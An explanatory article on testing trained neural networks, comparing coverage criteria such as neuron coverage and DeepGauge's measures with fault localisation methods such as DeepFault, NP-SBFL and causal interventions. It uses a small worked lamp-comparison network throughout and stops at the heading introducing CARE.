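# Targeted testing of neural networks by locating faulty neurons and layers, compared with full coverage

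## What it means to test a trained network, and what can be at fault in it

Testing a trained neural network means running it on chosen inputs and checking whether its outputs are acceptable. A neural network is a large arithmetic function whose parameters come from training on examples. No programmer wrote the rules it follows, so a tester cannot look for mistakes by reading it like a program. Since 2017, software engineers have tried to adapt two methods from ordinary software testing. One is coverage, where the tester picks inputs that together exercise every part of the network. The other is fault localisation, where the tester starts from inputs that produced wrong outputs, works out which neurons or layers are responsible, and aims further tests at them.

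Either way, someone has to know the right answer for each input, and working it out is often the most laborious part. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced coverage for networks, avoided this by running several networks built for the same task on the same input. If they disagree, at least one is wrong.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function to produce its activation. A common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights and biases step by step to reduce a loss, a number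 that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the correct ones.

Take a network that receives the brightness of a left lamp, $x_1$, and of a right lamp, $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and has to report which lamp is brighter. It has three hidden neurons and two outputs:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$$

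$$\text{left} = h_1 + h_3, \qquad \text{right} = h_2$$

The larger output is the answer. Neuron $h_1$ is active (above zero) when the left lamp is brighter, $h_2$ when the right lamp is, and $h_3$ when the two together are very bright. Three tests give these values:

| Test | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | left | right | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | left, correct |
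| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | right, correct |
| C | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | left, wrong |

On test C, $h_3$ adds 0.3 to the left output and nothing to the right. In general, the network's answer is wrong exactly when $x_2 > x_1 > 0.75$. If readings are spread evenly over the whole range, that is one input in 32. If the lamps in the training examples never went above 0.8, only one training example in 512 would come out wrong, so lowering the faulty weight would barely reduce the loss.

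### Failures, and what papers call faults

A failure is a wrong or forbidden output on a particular input, such as the wrong answer on test C. A fault is the part of the network, or of the program that trained it, that causes a class of failures. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) defines the terms similarly, with failure as a departure from correct service and fault as its root cause.

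The lamp network has infinitely many failures, and we can't tell from them alone where the fault is, because changes in different places would remove them all. The obvious candidate is the weight of 1 from $h_3$ to the left output, and setting it to 0 removes every failure. Lowering the bias of $h_3$ from −1.5 to −2 also works, because it keeps the neuron at zero on every possible input. Adding a weight of 1 from $h_3$ to the right output works as well, because $h_3$ then adds the same amount to both sides. Retraining with brighter lamps would probably work too.

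Ordinary programs are easier in this respect. De Souza, Chaim and Kon (2016), in *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization*, give an IEEE standard's definitions of three terms: a fault is an incorrect step, process or data definition in the code, an error is a wrong value that arises while the program runs, and a failure is the resulting wrong behaviour. An error has no clear counterpart in a network. A programmer can usually say what value a variable should hold at a given line, but nobody specified what $h_3$ should be on test C. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, a method for repairing trained networks, ask whether a misbehaving network contains a fault at all, since people commit faults in code while a network's misbehaviour emerges, and its makers expect some of it. They leave the question open and keep the word "fault" for convenience.

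Other researchers keep the word too, for at least five different things.

"Fault" often just means a misclassified input, which is a failure. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that no network classifies everything correctly, so a misclassification does not necessarily imply a bug. Counting misclassifications also overstates what a tester has found, because many inputs can fail for the same reason. *CAFD* (2026) therefore estimates the number of faults by clustering. It extracts features from the failing images with a standard image network, reduces their dimensions, and groups similar ones. Each cluster counts as one fault, and a test set detects that fault if it includes at least one member of the cluster. The lamp network's failures all lie in one corner of the input range, so they would presumably form one cluster. The procedure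 estimates how many faults there are but does not locate them in the network.

Sohn and colleagues treat a fault as a set of badly trained weights. No catalogue of such faults exists, so they created some by stopping training early, which kept the networks' accuracy below 90%, and also collected the failures that remained after full training. With faults defined this way, localisation can identify particular weights. Sohn and colleagues say they do not expect changing the weights to repair a network whose architecture is unsuitable.

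A backdoor, or neural Trojan, is a rule that an attacker plants in a network so that some trigger in the input produces an output the attacker chose. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* lists it as a separate symptom of misbehaviour. A learned shortcut is similar but involves no attacker. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes biased training sets of several hundred images each, built so that a network would, for instance, tell castles from palaces by whether the sky was cloudy. Tests on held-out images confirmed that the network had picked up the bias. The experimenters knew which rule they had planted, but this did not tell them which neurons carried it. Checking a localisation method's results requires knowing those neurons.

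A network can also be at fault for violating a property it should have, such as robustness or fairness. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, lists both among the aims of testing. A robust network gives the same answer after a small change to the input, and a fair network's answer does not depend on, say, an applicant's sex. Such a failure can be impossible to see from one input, since two loan decisions might each look acceptable until they are compared. A method that sorts runs into right and wrong therefore needs someone to define how to judge each run against the property first.

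Finally, the fault may lie in the program that did the training. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) examined 1,059 items from the code site GitHub and the forum Stack Overflow and interviewed 20 developers. They identified 92 kinds of fault in five categories: the model's structure, the shape and format of its data, training, use of graphics processors, and calls to the programming framework. Many of these faults never cause a crash. One developer loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order, and the program still ran. Another found that changing the learning rate, the size of each training step, by a factor of 10 or 100 moved accuracy by up to 10 to 15%. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) used this taxonomy to sort a set of 25 benchmark faults, seven of which were wrong hyperparameters,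 the settings that a programmer fixes before training.

The choice among these meanings determines what a tester can localise, because a localisation method can only return items of the kind it ranks. A method that ranks neurons, for example, cannot identify a wrong learning rate. A tool for that sort of fault has to examine the training program, as DEFault does. DEFault, the classifier in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), detected faulty programs with 97% accuracy and then identified causes such as a wrong batch size or number of training passes. Pei and colleagues looked for a fault in the training data. They trained one network on clean images of handwritten digits and another on a copy in which 30% of the nines were labelled 1, generated inputs on which the two disagreed, and searched the training set for the most similar images. The search correctly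 identified 95.6% of the mislabelled examples. A method that ranks neurons would still have ranked some neuron first in that network, even though the fault was in the data. A highly ranked neuron is therefore called only "suspicious", because its rank is a hypothesis about where the fault is.

### Coverage and debugging in ordinary programs

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that a test suite runs at least once. It is appealing because tests cannot reveal a mistake in a statement they never run. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a European space standard that requires 100% statement coverage for software at two levels of criticality.

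Once a test does fail, the record of which statements ran becomes useful for debugging. Spectrum-based fault localisation compares the failing runs with the passing ones. For each statement it takes four counts: $c_{ef}$ and $c_{nf}$, the failing tests that did and did not execute the statement, and $c_{ep}$ and $c_{np}$, the same for passing tests. A formula turns the counts into a suspiciousness score. Two of the best known are Tarantula and Ochiai, where $f$ is the share of the failing tests that execute the statement and $p$ the share of the passing tests that do:

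$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{f}{f+p}, \qquad \text{Ochiai} = \frac{c_{ef}}{\sqrt{(c_{ef}+c_{nf})(c_{ef}+c_{ep})}}$$

*VoxelSBFL* (2026) gives the example of a fee calculation program with two failing tests and three passing ones. Both failing tests run a block of code that no passing test runs, so its Tarantula score is 1/(1 + 0) = 1, the maximum, and the programmer looks there first. A block that all five tests run would score 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 by Tarantula and $2/\sqrt{2 \times 5} \approx 0.63$ by Ochiai. *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2026) notes that repair tools such as GenProg use such rankings to choose which statements to change.

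The scores measure association and can mislead. De Souza and colleagues describe how a faulty statement in a program's main class may rank too low because every passing and failing run executes it, while a harmless statement in an error handler ranks high because it runs only after something else has gone wrong. They add that most evaluations used small programs with a single fault. One alternative in their survey uses intervention, replacing the value at a statement during a failing run and ranking the statement higher if the run then passes. Researchers have adapted both approaches to neural networks, beginning with *DeepFault* (2019), which ranks neurons by suspiciousness and generates inputs to activate the top ones.

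### Coverage criteria for networks

Statement coverage is nearly useless on a network, because almost any input runs all of the code. When Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, the inputs executed 100% of the lines of Python every time. Any useful criterion has to be based on the values that neurons take.

A coverage criterion is a rule that lists test requirements, and coverage is the share of them that a test suite meets. Statement coverage, for example, has one requirement for each statement in the program. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show that this textbook definition implies that adding a test can never lower coverage, that the order of the tests cannot matter, and that coverage has a maximum at which to stop. Not every proposed measure has these properties. One that they examine uses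 the variance of a neuron's outputs, which can fall when tests are added. Two tests that give 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, but adding two more that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

The five criteria below have these properties. $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ is the set of tests, and $\phi(x,n)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on test $x$.

**Neuron coverage**, from Pei and colleagues, has one requirement per neuron: at least one test must drive it above a threshold $t$.

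$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\lvert\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ \phi(x,n) > t\}\rvert}{\lvert N \rvert}$$

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all $x$", but the surrounding text makes clear that one test is enough to cover a neuron. The lamp network example uses $t = 0$ and counts only hidden neurons, as *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) does. Test A activates $h_1$, for a coverage of 1/3. Test B adds $h_2$, which raises coverage to 2/3. Test C activates $h_2$ again and $h_3$ for the first time, which brings coverage to 100%.

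That figure depends a lot on the threshold. At $t = 0.5$ only $h_1$ on test A qualifies, and coverage is 33%; at 0.75 it is zero. Pei and colleagues used 0.75 but, where layers had different output ranges, first rescaled each layer so that its lowest activation became 0 and its highest 1. With that rescaling, the lamp tests again give 100% coverage, because the strongest neuron in the layer always counts as 1. Coverage can vary as much in real networks. Using the standard test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Usman and colleagues measured 99% neuron coverage in one network at a threshold of 0.5 and 14% at 0.75.

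A test set can also reach full neuron coverage without any test failing. If we change the readings in test C to 0.9 and 0.7, $h_3$ is active, coverage is still 100%, and all three answers are correct. Experiments are needed to measure how closely coverage correlates with failures in practice.

Ma and colleagues wanted finer requirements than whether a neuron is on or off. They ran the training data through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest activations, $\mathrm{low}_n$ and $\mathrm{high}_n$. Values between the two make up the neuron's major function region, and values outside it are corner cases. With training lamps no brighter than 0.8, the ranges in the lamp network are 0 to 0.8 for $h_1$ and $h_2$, and 0 to 0.1 for $h_3$.

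**k-multisection coverage** cuts each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections $S_1^n, \dots, S_k^n$ and requires a test to land in each.

$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T,k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} \lvert\{S_i^n : \exists x \in T,\ \phi(x,n) \in S_i^n\}\rvert}{k\,\lvert N \rvert}$$

**Boundary coverage** measures activations outside the range, on both sides. Let $U$ be the set of neurons that some test pushes above $\mathrm{high}_n$, and $L$ the set that some test pushes below $\mathrm{low}_n$. **Strong-activation coverage** uses only $U$.

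$$\mathrm{NBC}(T) = \frac{\lvert U \rvert + \lvert L \rvert}{2\,\lvert N \rvert}, \qquad \mathrm{SNAC}(T) = \frac{\lvert U \rvert}{\lvert N \rvert}$$

**Top-k coverage** requires each neuron in layer $i$ to be in $\mathrm{top}_k(x,i)$, the set of the $k$ most active neurons in that layer, for at least one test input $x$.

$$\mathrm{TKNC}(T,k) = \frac{\left\lvert \bigcup_{x \in T} \bigcup_{i} \mathrm{top}_k(x,i) \right\rvert}{\lvert N \rvert}$$

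The table shows the results of applying the criteria to the lamp tests, alongside published figures for LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 268 neurons. The LeNet-5 figures are for the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

| Criterion | Lamp network, tests A to C | LeNet-5, MNIST test set |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3 of 3 ($t=0$) | 83.6% (Pei and colleagues) |
| k-multisection | 4 of 6 ($k=2$) | 68.5% ($k=1{,}000$; Ma and colleagues) |
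| Boundary | 1 of 6 | 8.6% (Ma and colleagues) |
| Strong activation | 1 of 3 | 14.9% (Ma and colleagues) |
| Top-k | 3 of 3 ($k=1$) | 49.3% ($k=1$; Ma and colleagues) |

The only corner case in the lamp network is $h_3$ on test C, where it reaches 0.3 against a training maximum of 0.1. Three of the six boundary requirements can never be met, because ReLU never goes below zero and the training minimum of every neuron is already zero. Some requirements in real networks are very hard to meet but not impossible. When Pei and colleagues timed how long their method took to reach 100% neuron coverage, they left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons hardly ever became active.

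Full coverage means meeting all or nearly all requirements, and the number of requirements also grows with the network. Ma and colleagues counted 94,059 neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015. With 1,000 sections per neuron, that makes 94 million requirements, and their 5,000 test images met 43% of them.

A tester of the lamp network who already has test C could try to meet the remaining coverage requirements, for example with a test that drives $h_2$ above 0.4. No such test can fail, because failures need both lamps above 0.75. The tester could instead suspect $h_3$ and draw inputs that activate it. One in four of those inputs fails, compared with one in 32 drawn from the whole range. If the tester suspected $h_1$ and drew inputs that activate it, no test would fail, because the network is always right when the left lamp is brighter. With a limited number of tests, a tester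 can either spread them over every requirement of a coverage criterion or concentrate them on the parts that a localisation method links to known failures, at the risk that the method has picked the wrong parts.

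## Locating neurons by counting when they are active

The simplest way to find suspect neurons is to note which ones tend to be active when the network is wrong. *DeepFault*, by Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, does this by treating each neuron like a statement in a program. A neuron counts as executed if its activation is above a set threshold, and as not executed otherwise. The evidence is purely observational because the method never changes the network.

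### From counts to a ranking

A neuron's hit spectrum consists of four counts over a test set. The network failed on $a_f$ inputs and succeeded on $a_s$ inputs when the neuron was active, and $n_f$ and $n_s$ are the corresponding counts for when it was inactive. DeepFault keeps these counts only for hidden neurons, because input neurons only hold the pixels and output neurons mostly add up the previous layer's outputs. It also keeps separate counts for each class of input (each digit, for example), since inputs of one class produce similar activations.

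The lamp network shows why it helps to count each class separately. Suppose a tester runs 320 readings spread evenly over the whole range, with a threshold of zero. Ten of them fail, and in all ten the right lamp is brighter. Neuron $h_2$ is active on all ten failures and on 150 of the 310 successes. Its Tarantula score is 0.67, which is high only because $h_2$ detects the class in which the failures occur. Among the 160 readings where the right lamp is brighter, $h_2$ is always active and its score drops to 0.5, the value for a neuron with no link to failure. The faulty neuron, $h_3$, is active on ten failures and ten successes in that class and scores 0.94.

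DeepFault can use any of three formulas. Tarantula and Ochiai are the same as in program debugging, with $a_f$, $n_f$, $a_s$ and $n_s$ in place of $c_{ef}$, $c_{nf}$, $c_{ep}$ and $c_{np}$. D* raises the number of failing activations to a power, which Eniser and colleagues set to 3.

$$D^* = \frac{a_f^{\,3}}{a_s+n_f}$$

The formulas can disagree. Suppose a network fails on 20 of 100 inputs, and two of its neurons have these counts:

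| Neuron | $a_f$ | $a_s$ | $n_f$ | $n_s$ | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 20 | 4 | 60 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 171 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 15 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 8 |

Tarantula puts B first because B is active only when the network fails. B would still score 1.00 if it had been active on only one failing input, so the score doesn't reflect the amount of evidence. Ochiai and D* put A first because A is active on 16 of the 20 failures, and D* does so by a wide margin because it cubes that number. Neither ranking is clearly better for a tester, since B accounts for few failures and A might just be active on many inputs of every kind.

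DeepFault then selects the $k$ highest-scoring neurons. Eniser and colleagues see little value in selecting only one, since many neurons contribute to a network's output. When scores are tied, DeepFault selects the neuron closer to the output first, on the grounds that later layers represent the input in more meaningful terms. In *DeepLocalize* (2021), Wardat, Le and Rajan introduce a tool for finding mistakes in a network's structure and describe DeepFault as aimed at training faults instead.

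### Making inputs that raise the suspicious neurons

The second half of DeepFault uses the ranking to generate tests. It starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and computes the gradient of each suspicious neuron's activation with respect to every pixel, which is how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. It averages these gradients over the $k$ suspicious neurons, multiplies the average by a step size, and adds it to the image. No pixel may change by more than 10% of its range, and the changed image must still be valid.

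In the lamp network, raising $h_3$ means making both lamps brighter by the same amount. At readings of 0.7 and 0.9, the network correctly answers "right" by 0.2 to 0.1. Adding 0.1 to both readings gives 0.8 and 1.0, which is test C, and the network wrongly answers "left". This is a real failure because the right lamp is still brighter, and the tester found it by raising the faulty neuron's value.

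With more neurons the gradients can conflict, because brightening a pixel may raise one neuron's activation and lower another's. In the experiments of Eniser and colleagues, the new inputs still raised the activation of 91 to 99% of the chosen neurons on MNIST and 88 to 92% on CIFAR-10. The images changed on average by only about 5% of the largest possible change on MNIST and by under 1% on CIFAR-10. Making one input took about a second on MNIST and 24 seconds on CIFAR-10, where the time rose from 3 seconds for 10 neurons to 48 seconds for 50.

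### What DeepFault's experiments found

Eniser and colleagues tested six small networks. The three for MNIST had 150 or 160 hidden neurons and classified 95 to 96.6% of the test images correctly. The three for CIFAR-10 were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and classified 70 to 76% correctly. For each formula and each $k$, they made 100 new inputs, ten per class, and measured how many the network still classified correctly. As a baseline, they made 500 inputs that raised the activation of randomly chosen neurons, distributed across the layers in roughly the same way as the suspicious ones. Low accuracy counts as success because the inputs are meant to make the network fail.

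| Network | $k$ | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| MNIST_1 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| MNIST_2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| MNIST_2 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| MNIST_3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| MNIST_3 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR_1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR_2 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
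| CIFAR_3 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The ranking is clearly informative on MNIST. Raising the activation of a single neuron chosen by Ochiai made the first network fail on 84% of the new inputs, compared with 41% for a random neuron. Even 41% is high, which shows how easily these networks fail when inputs are changed to raise any neuron's activation. Random selection causes fewer failures as $k$ grows, presumably because the gradients of unrelated neurons partly cancel out. The suspicious neurons seem to respond to similar changes in the input, since inputs made to raise only the top few usually raised the next ones in the ranking too.

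On CIFAR-10, the results depended heavily on the formula. Tarantula beat random choice on all three networks, while Ochiai was only slightly better than random choice on CIFAR_3 at $k=10$. D* did worse than random choice on CIFAR_1, with an accuracy of 0.90 against 0.79. However, a significance test found no reliable difference between D* and random choice on the CIFAR-10 networks.

The location of the chosen neurons may partly explain this. In the eight-layer MNIST_3, most of the suspicious neurons lay in layers 4 to 8 whichever formula was used. In CIFAR_3, D* chose mostly neurons in the early layers, but Tarantula did not. Eniser and colleagues observed that new inputs were more likely to fail when the suspicious neurons lay deeper, which they attribute to the greater influence of later layers on the final decision. The rule for breaking ties also favours deep layers, so the ranking may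 favour them even where the counts do not. D* was also at a disadvantage on CIFAR-10 because the new inputs raised only 70% of its top 50 neurons when these were the target, compared with 94% for Tarantula.

### Ranking pathways instead of single neurons

A neuron can be active without contributing to the answer. On test C, $h_2$ has an activation of 0.2, but its weight to the left output is zero, so it does nothing to produce the wrong answer "left". DeepFault still counts the failure against both $h_2$ and $h_3$. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, by Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, introduces NP-SBFL, which is meant to count only neurons that contributed to the answer.

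It finds them with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining a network's decisions. The method starts with the value of the winning output and distributes it backwards, giving each neuron a share in proportion to what it contributed. If $x_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ its weight to neuron $k$ in the next layer, its relevance is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i x_i w_{ik}}\, R_k$$

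On test C the winning output is "left", with a value of 0.3. All of it came from $h_3$, so $h_3$ gets a relevance of 0.3 and the other two hidden neurons get zero. NP-SBFL then selects the critical neurons in each layer, which are the smallest set whose total relevance exceeds 70% of the output's value. Here the only critical neuron is $h_3$.

The rest resembles DeepFault. NP-SBFL builds hit spectra for the critical neurons, with an activation threshold of zero, and scores them by Tarantula, Ochiai or Barinel, which is simply $a_f/(a_f+a_s)$. The top $k$ neurons in each layer together form the suspicious pathway. Raising them all at once can fail, because pushing up a neuron in one layer may switch off a neuron in another. NP-SBFL therefore works through the layers in stages. With $a_l$ as the summed activation of the suspicious neurons in layer $l$, each stage changes the input to increase

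$$a_l + \sum_{l'=1}^{l} \bigl(a_{l'} - \lvert a_l - a_{l'}\rvert\bigr)$$

The sum rewards activity in the earlier layers as well, and the subtracted term penalises a stage that raises activity in one layer more than in another.

Hashemifar and colleagues compared this with DeepFault on networks with the same design as those in the original experiments. They also tested a version that selects pathways the same way but raises all the neurons in one stage. The table gives the accuracy on the new inputs with Tarantula, for the smallest $k$ they tried (1 on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10).

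| Network | DeepFault | Pathways, single stage | Pathways, staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 38.2% | 25.1% | 47.5% |
| MNIST_2 | 43.8% | 65.4% | 34.0% |
| MNIST_3 | 62.3% | 40.7% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR_1 | 42.3% | 60.0% | 30.8% |
| CIFAR_2 | 62.6% | 47.4% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR_3 | 93.0% | 56.1% | 41.2% |

The staged version with Tarantula caused more failures than DeepFault in 16 of 18 cases, which covered six networks and three values of $k$. It also made networks fail on four other image collections, including traffic signs and faces, but those tests had no baseline. DeepFault did worse here than in its own paper. With Ochiai and $k=1$ on MNIST_1, the network's accuracy was 54%, while Eniser and colleagues had reported 16%. Hashemifar and colleagues started from all 9,631 correctly classified test images, whereas the original test used 100 new inputs, and this difference may account for part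 of the gap.

The comparison does not show whether pathways are better targets than individual neurons. The single-stage version uses the same kind of ranking as the staged one, yet it beat DeepFault in only 11 of the 18 cases, so much of the staged version's advantage seems to come from how it changes the inputs. The staged version also changed the images more. On MNIST, its total change per image was 1.4 to 2.2 times DeepFault's, and its largest change to a single pixel was nearly twice as big. A larger change will usually cause more failures whichever neurons it targets. NP-SBFL also takes $k$ neurons from each layer, whereas DeepFault as published takes $k$ from the whole network. The experiments did not include a comparison with randomly chosen pathways and equal image changes, which would have separated these effects.

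Tarantula's good results raise a further doubt. A neuron's relevance is proportional to its activation, so a critical neuron is always active when the threshold is zero. If NP-SBFL counts only the inputs on which a neuron was critical, then $n_f$ and $n_s$ are both zero. Tarantula then gives 0.5 to every neuron that was critical on at least one failure and one success, so it cannot rank them. Ochiai becomes the square root of Barinel, so the two rank neurons identically. The published algorithm is unclear about which inputs it counts, but the accuracies for Ochiai and Barinel are identical in 16 of the 18 staged cases, as expected if it counts only inputs on which the neuron was critical. If so, Tarantula may have chosen its "suspicious" neurons largely arbitrarily from the critical ones.

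Hashemifar and colleagues also report a "fault detection rate" of 96.75% for NP-SBFL with Tarantula, against 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai. The rate appears to be the share of failing inputs that activated the suspicious pathway. This would explain why the paper finds correlations of 0.9 or more between activating the pathways and detecting faults, since both quantities would then measure activation. The rate cannot be the share of new inputs that failed, because DeepFault with Ochiai has a rate of 100% on CIFAR_3, where the network classified over 99% of the same inputs correctly.

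### Influence is not fault

Both methods infer that a neuron is badly trained if the network fails when the tester raises that neuron's activation. Eniser and colleagues conclude that the weights of the neurons they identified "are insufficiently trained". But strongly raising the activation of a neuron that works well can also make a network fail.

When a network misreads handwritten fours as nines, those fours probably look a little like nines. A neuron that correctly detects the closed loop of a nine will then be active on many of them and on few of the clearly written fours, so its hit spectrum for the class "four" makes it highly suspicious. If a tester changes a clear four to raise that neuron's activation, the network may well classify it as a nine. The neuron has worked correctly throughout, and the fault, if there is one, could lie in the weights that combine its activation with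 others. Several such neurons would also pull the image in the same direction, which would explain why DeepFault's suspicious neurons kept their effect at $k=10$ when random ones lost theirs.

The usual way of scoring new inputs makes the problem worse. *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) explains that testers assume a changed input has the same correct answer as the original. In the lamp network, suppose a tester picks the healthy neuron $h_1$ and starts from the readings 0.45 and 0.55, where "right" is correct. To raise $h_1$, the tester brightens the left lamp and dims the right one by 0.1 each, giving 0.55 and 0.45. The network now correctly answers "left", but the tester records a failure because the original answer was "right". This should matter less for DeepFault's images, because small changes to a photograph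 rarely alter what it shows. Still, testers cannot tell $h_1$ from $h_3$ using only a drop in accuracy on the new inputs.

The random baseline addresses only part of the objection, because it shows only that the suspicious neurons affect the output more than other neurons in similar layers do. Showing that they are also badly trained would require comparing them with equally influential neurons that are not suspicious, or changing their weights and checking whether the original failures go away. Eniser and colleagues left repair to future work.

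Guo and colleagues later ran a rough version of that second check. They took the neurons that DeepFault ranked highest in the last hidden layer, reversed the sign of their weights, and measured the error rate again. If these neurons were causing errors, the rate should fall. On a mixture of 80% ordinary test images and 20% adversarial inputs, reversing a tenth of the layer lowered the error rate slightly on both MNIST networks, for example from 27.0% to 25.6%. It raised the error rate slightly on all four networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Reversing a fifth made all six networks worse, and reversing three fifths raised error rates to between 64% and 96%. Guo and colleagues explain that neurons linked to errors also help to classify other inputs.

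Reversal reduced errors more when the test set contained more adversarial inputs. With adversarial inputs only, the error rate of one MNIST network fell from 100% to 89%. This is weak evidence, because a network that is wrong on every input cannot get worse. The check is also crude because a badly trained weight need not have the wrong sign, and the comparison did not include randomly chosen neurons. Even so, it does not support the idea that DeepFault's top neurons are mainly a source of error.

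Program debugging has the same difficulty. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues, 2026) lists situations that counts cannot resolve, such as two faults that would each cause the failure alone, or a fault whose effect is cancelled before it reaches the output.

### How the threshold and the test set change the ranking

The ranking can be interpreted only if the counts are stable, but they depend on two choices that have nothing to do with the fault. One is the activation threshold. *DeepFault* describes it as predefined without giving a value, while NP-SBFL uses zero. In the lamp network, a threshold of zero puts $h_3$ clearly first. At 0.5, no failing input activates any hidden neuron, because on those inputs $h_1$ is always zero, $h_2$ stays below 0.25, and $h_3$ never goes above 0.5. Every neuron then has $a_f = 0$, and the method finds no suspect.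 Guo and colleagues show that two neurons in the same network can have different ranges of typical outputs, so a value that is high for one may be ordinary for the other. Their tool, SUNTest, sets a separate threshold for each neuron.

The other choice is which failures the test set contains. MNIST_1 gets about 340 of the 10,000 test images wrong, so the ranking for each class depends on only about 34 failures, which may have several causes. Suppose that neurons A and B from the earlier example respond to different kinds of failure, and that a second test set contains more of B's kind. If A is now active on 5 of the 20 failures and B on 16, with the successes unchanged, A's Ochiai score falls from 0.60 to 0.22 and B's rises from 0.50 to 0.89. B then replaces A as the more suspicious neuron, even though the network is the same.

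*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of instability in language models. It examined neurons whose activity predicts that a model will give a wrong answer. Cavus and colleagues selected these neurons with a statistical classifier instead of hit spectra, but they too relied only on observed activity. In Gemma 3 4B, which has about four billion parameters, the selected neurons did predict errors, but 19 of the 22 were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out. When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled data, on average only 45 to 69% of the neurons chosen in either of two selections were chosen in both. If two neurons are nearly always active together, counts cannot show which of them matters. Separating them requires changing one while holding the other fixed. The repair method CARE takes this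 approach, ranking neurons by intervening on them.

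## Locating neurons by intervening on them

To intervene on a neuron, a tester holds its activation at a chosen value on every input and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. This can give a different result from only observing the neuron. In the lamp network, $h_2$ is zero whenever the left lamp is brighter, and the network never fails on those inputs, so a zero from $h_2$ seems to go with correct answers. But if the tester holds $h_2$ at zero on all inputs, the network can no longer answer "right" and fails on half of them (counting a tie between the outputs as a failure). In ordinary runs, which lamp is brighter determines both whether $h_2$ is zero and whether a failure is possible. Fixing the value of $h_2$ removes the lamps' influence on it and so isolates its effect on the answer.

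### Networks as causal models

A structural causal model describes a system as a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from its direct causes. Some causes, called exogenous variables, come from outside the model. The do-operator, written $do(x=\beta)$, replaces the function of $x$ with the constant $\beta$ and leaves all the other functions alone. $\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x=\beta)]$ is the average of $y$ after that replacement, while $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x=\beta]$ is its average over the cases where $x$ happened to equal $\beta$. If $y$ is 1 for a failure of the lamp network and 0 otherwise, then

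$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid h_2=0] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(h_2=0)] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) prove in *Neural Network Attributions* that any feed-forward network can be read as a structural causal model. Each neuron is a function of the layer before it, and exogenous variables set the inputs. Inputs may be correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, but no input causes another. In medicine, researchers usually have to assume such a model and estimate its functions from data. With a trained network they don't have to do either, because the architecture and weights give every function exactly.

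The standard measure for a variable with two values is the average causal effect, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x=1)] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x=0)]$. Neurons take a continuous range of values, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare each imposed value with a baseline:

$$\mathrm{ACE}^{y}_{do(x=\alpha)} = \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x=\alpha)] - \text{baseline}_x$$

They prefer this to the gradient, which is the slope at a single input and so depends on the values of the other variables. For the function $x_1x_2$ at the point (5, 1000), the slope is 1000 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$, although both variables play the same role in the formula. Averaging over the other variables removes this dependence.

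### How CARE ranks and changes neurons

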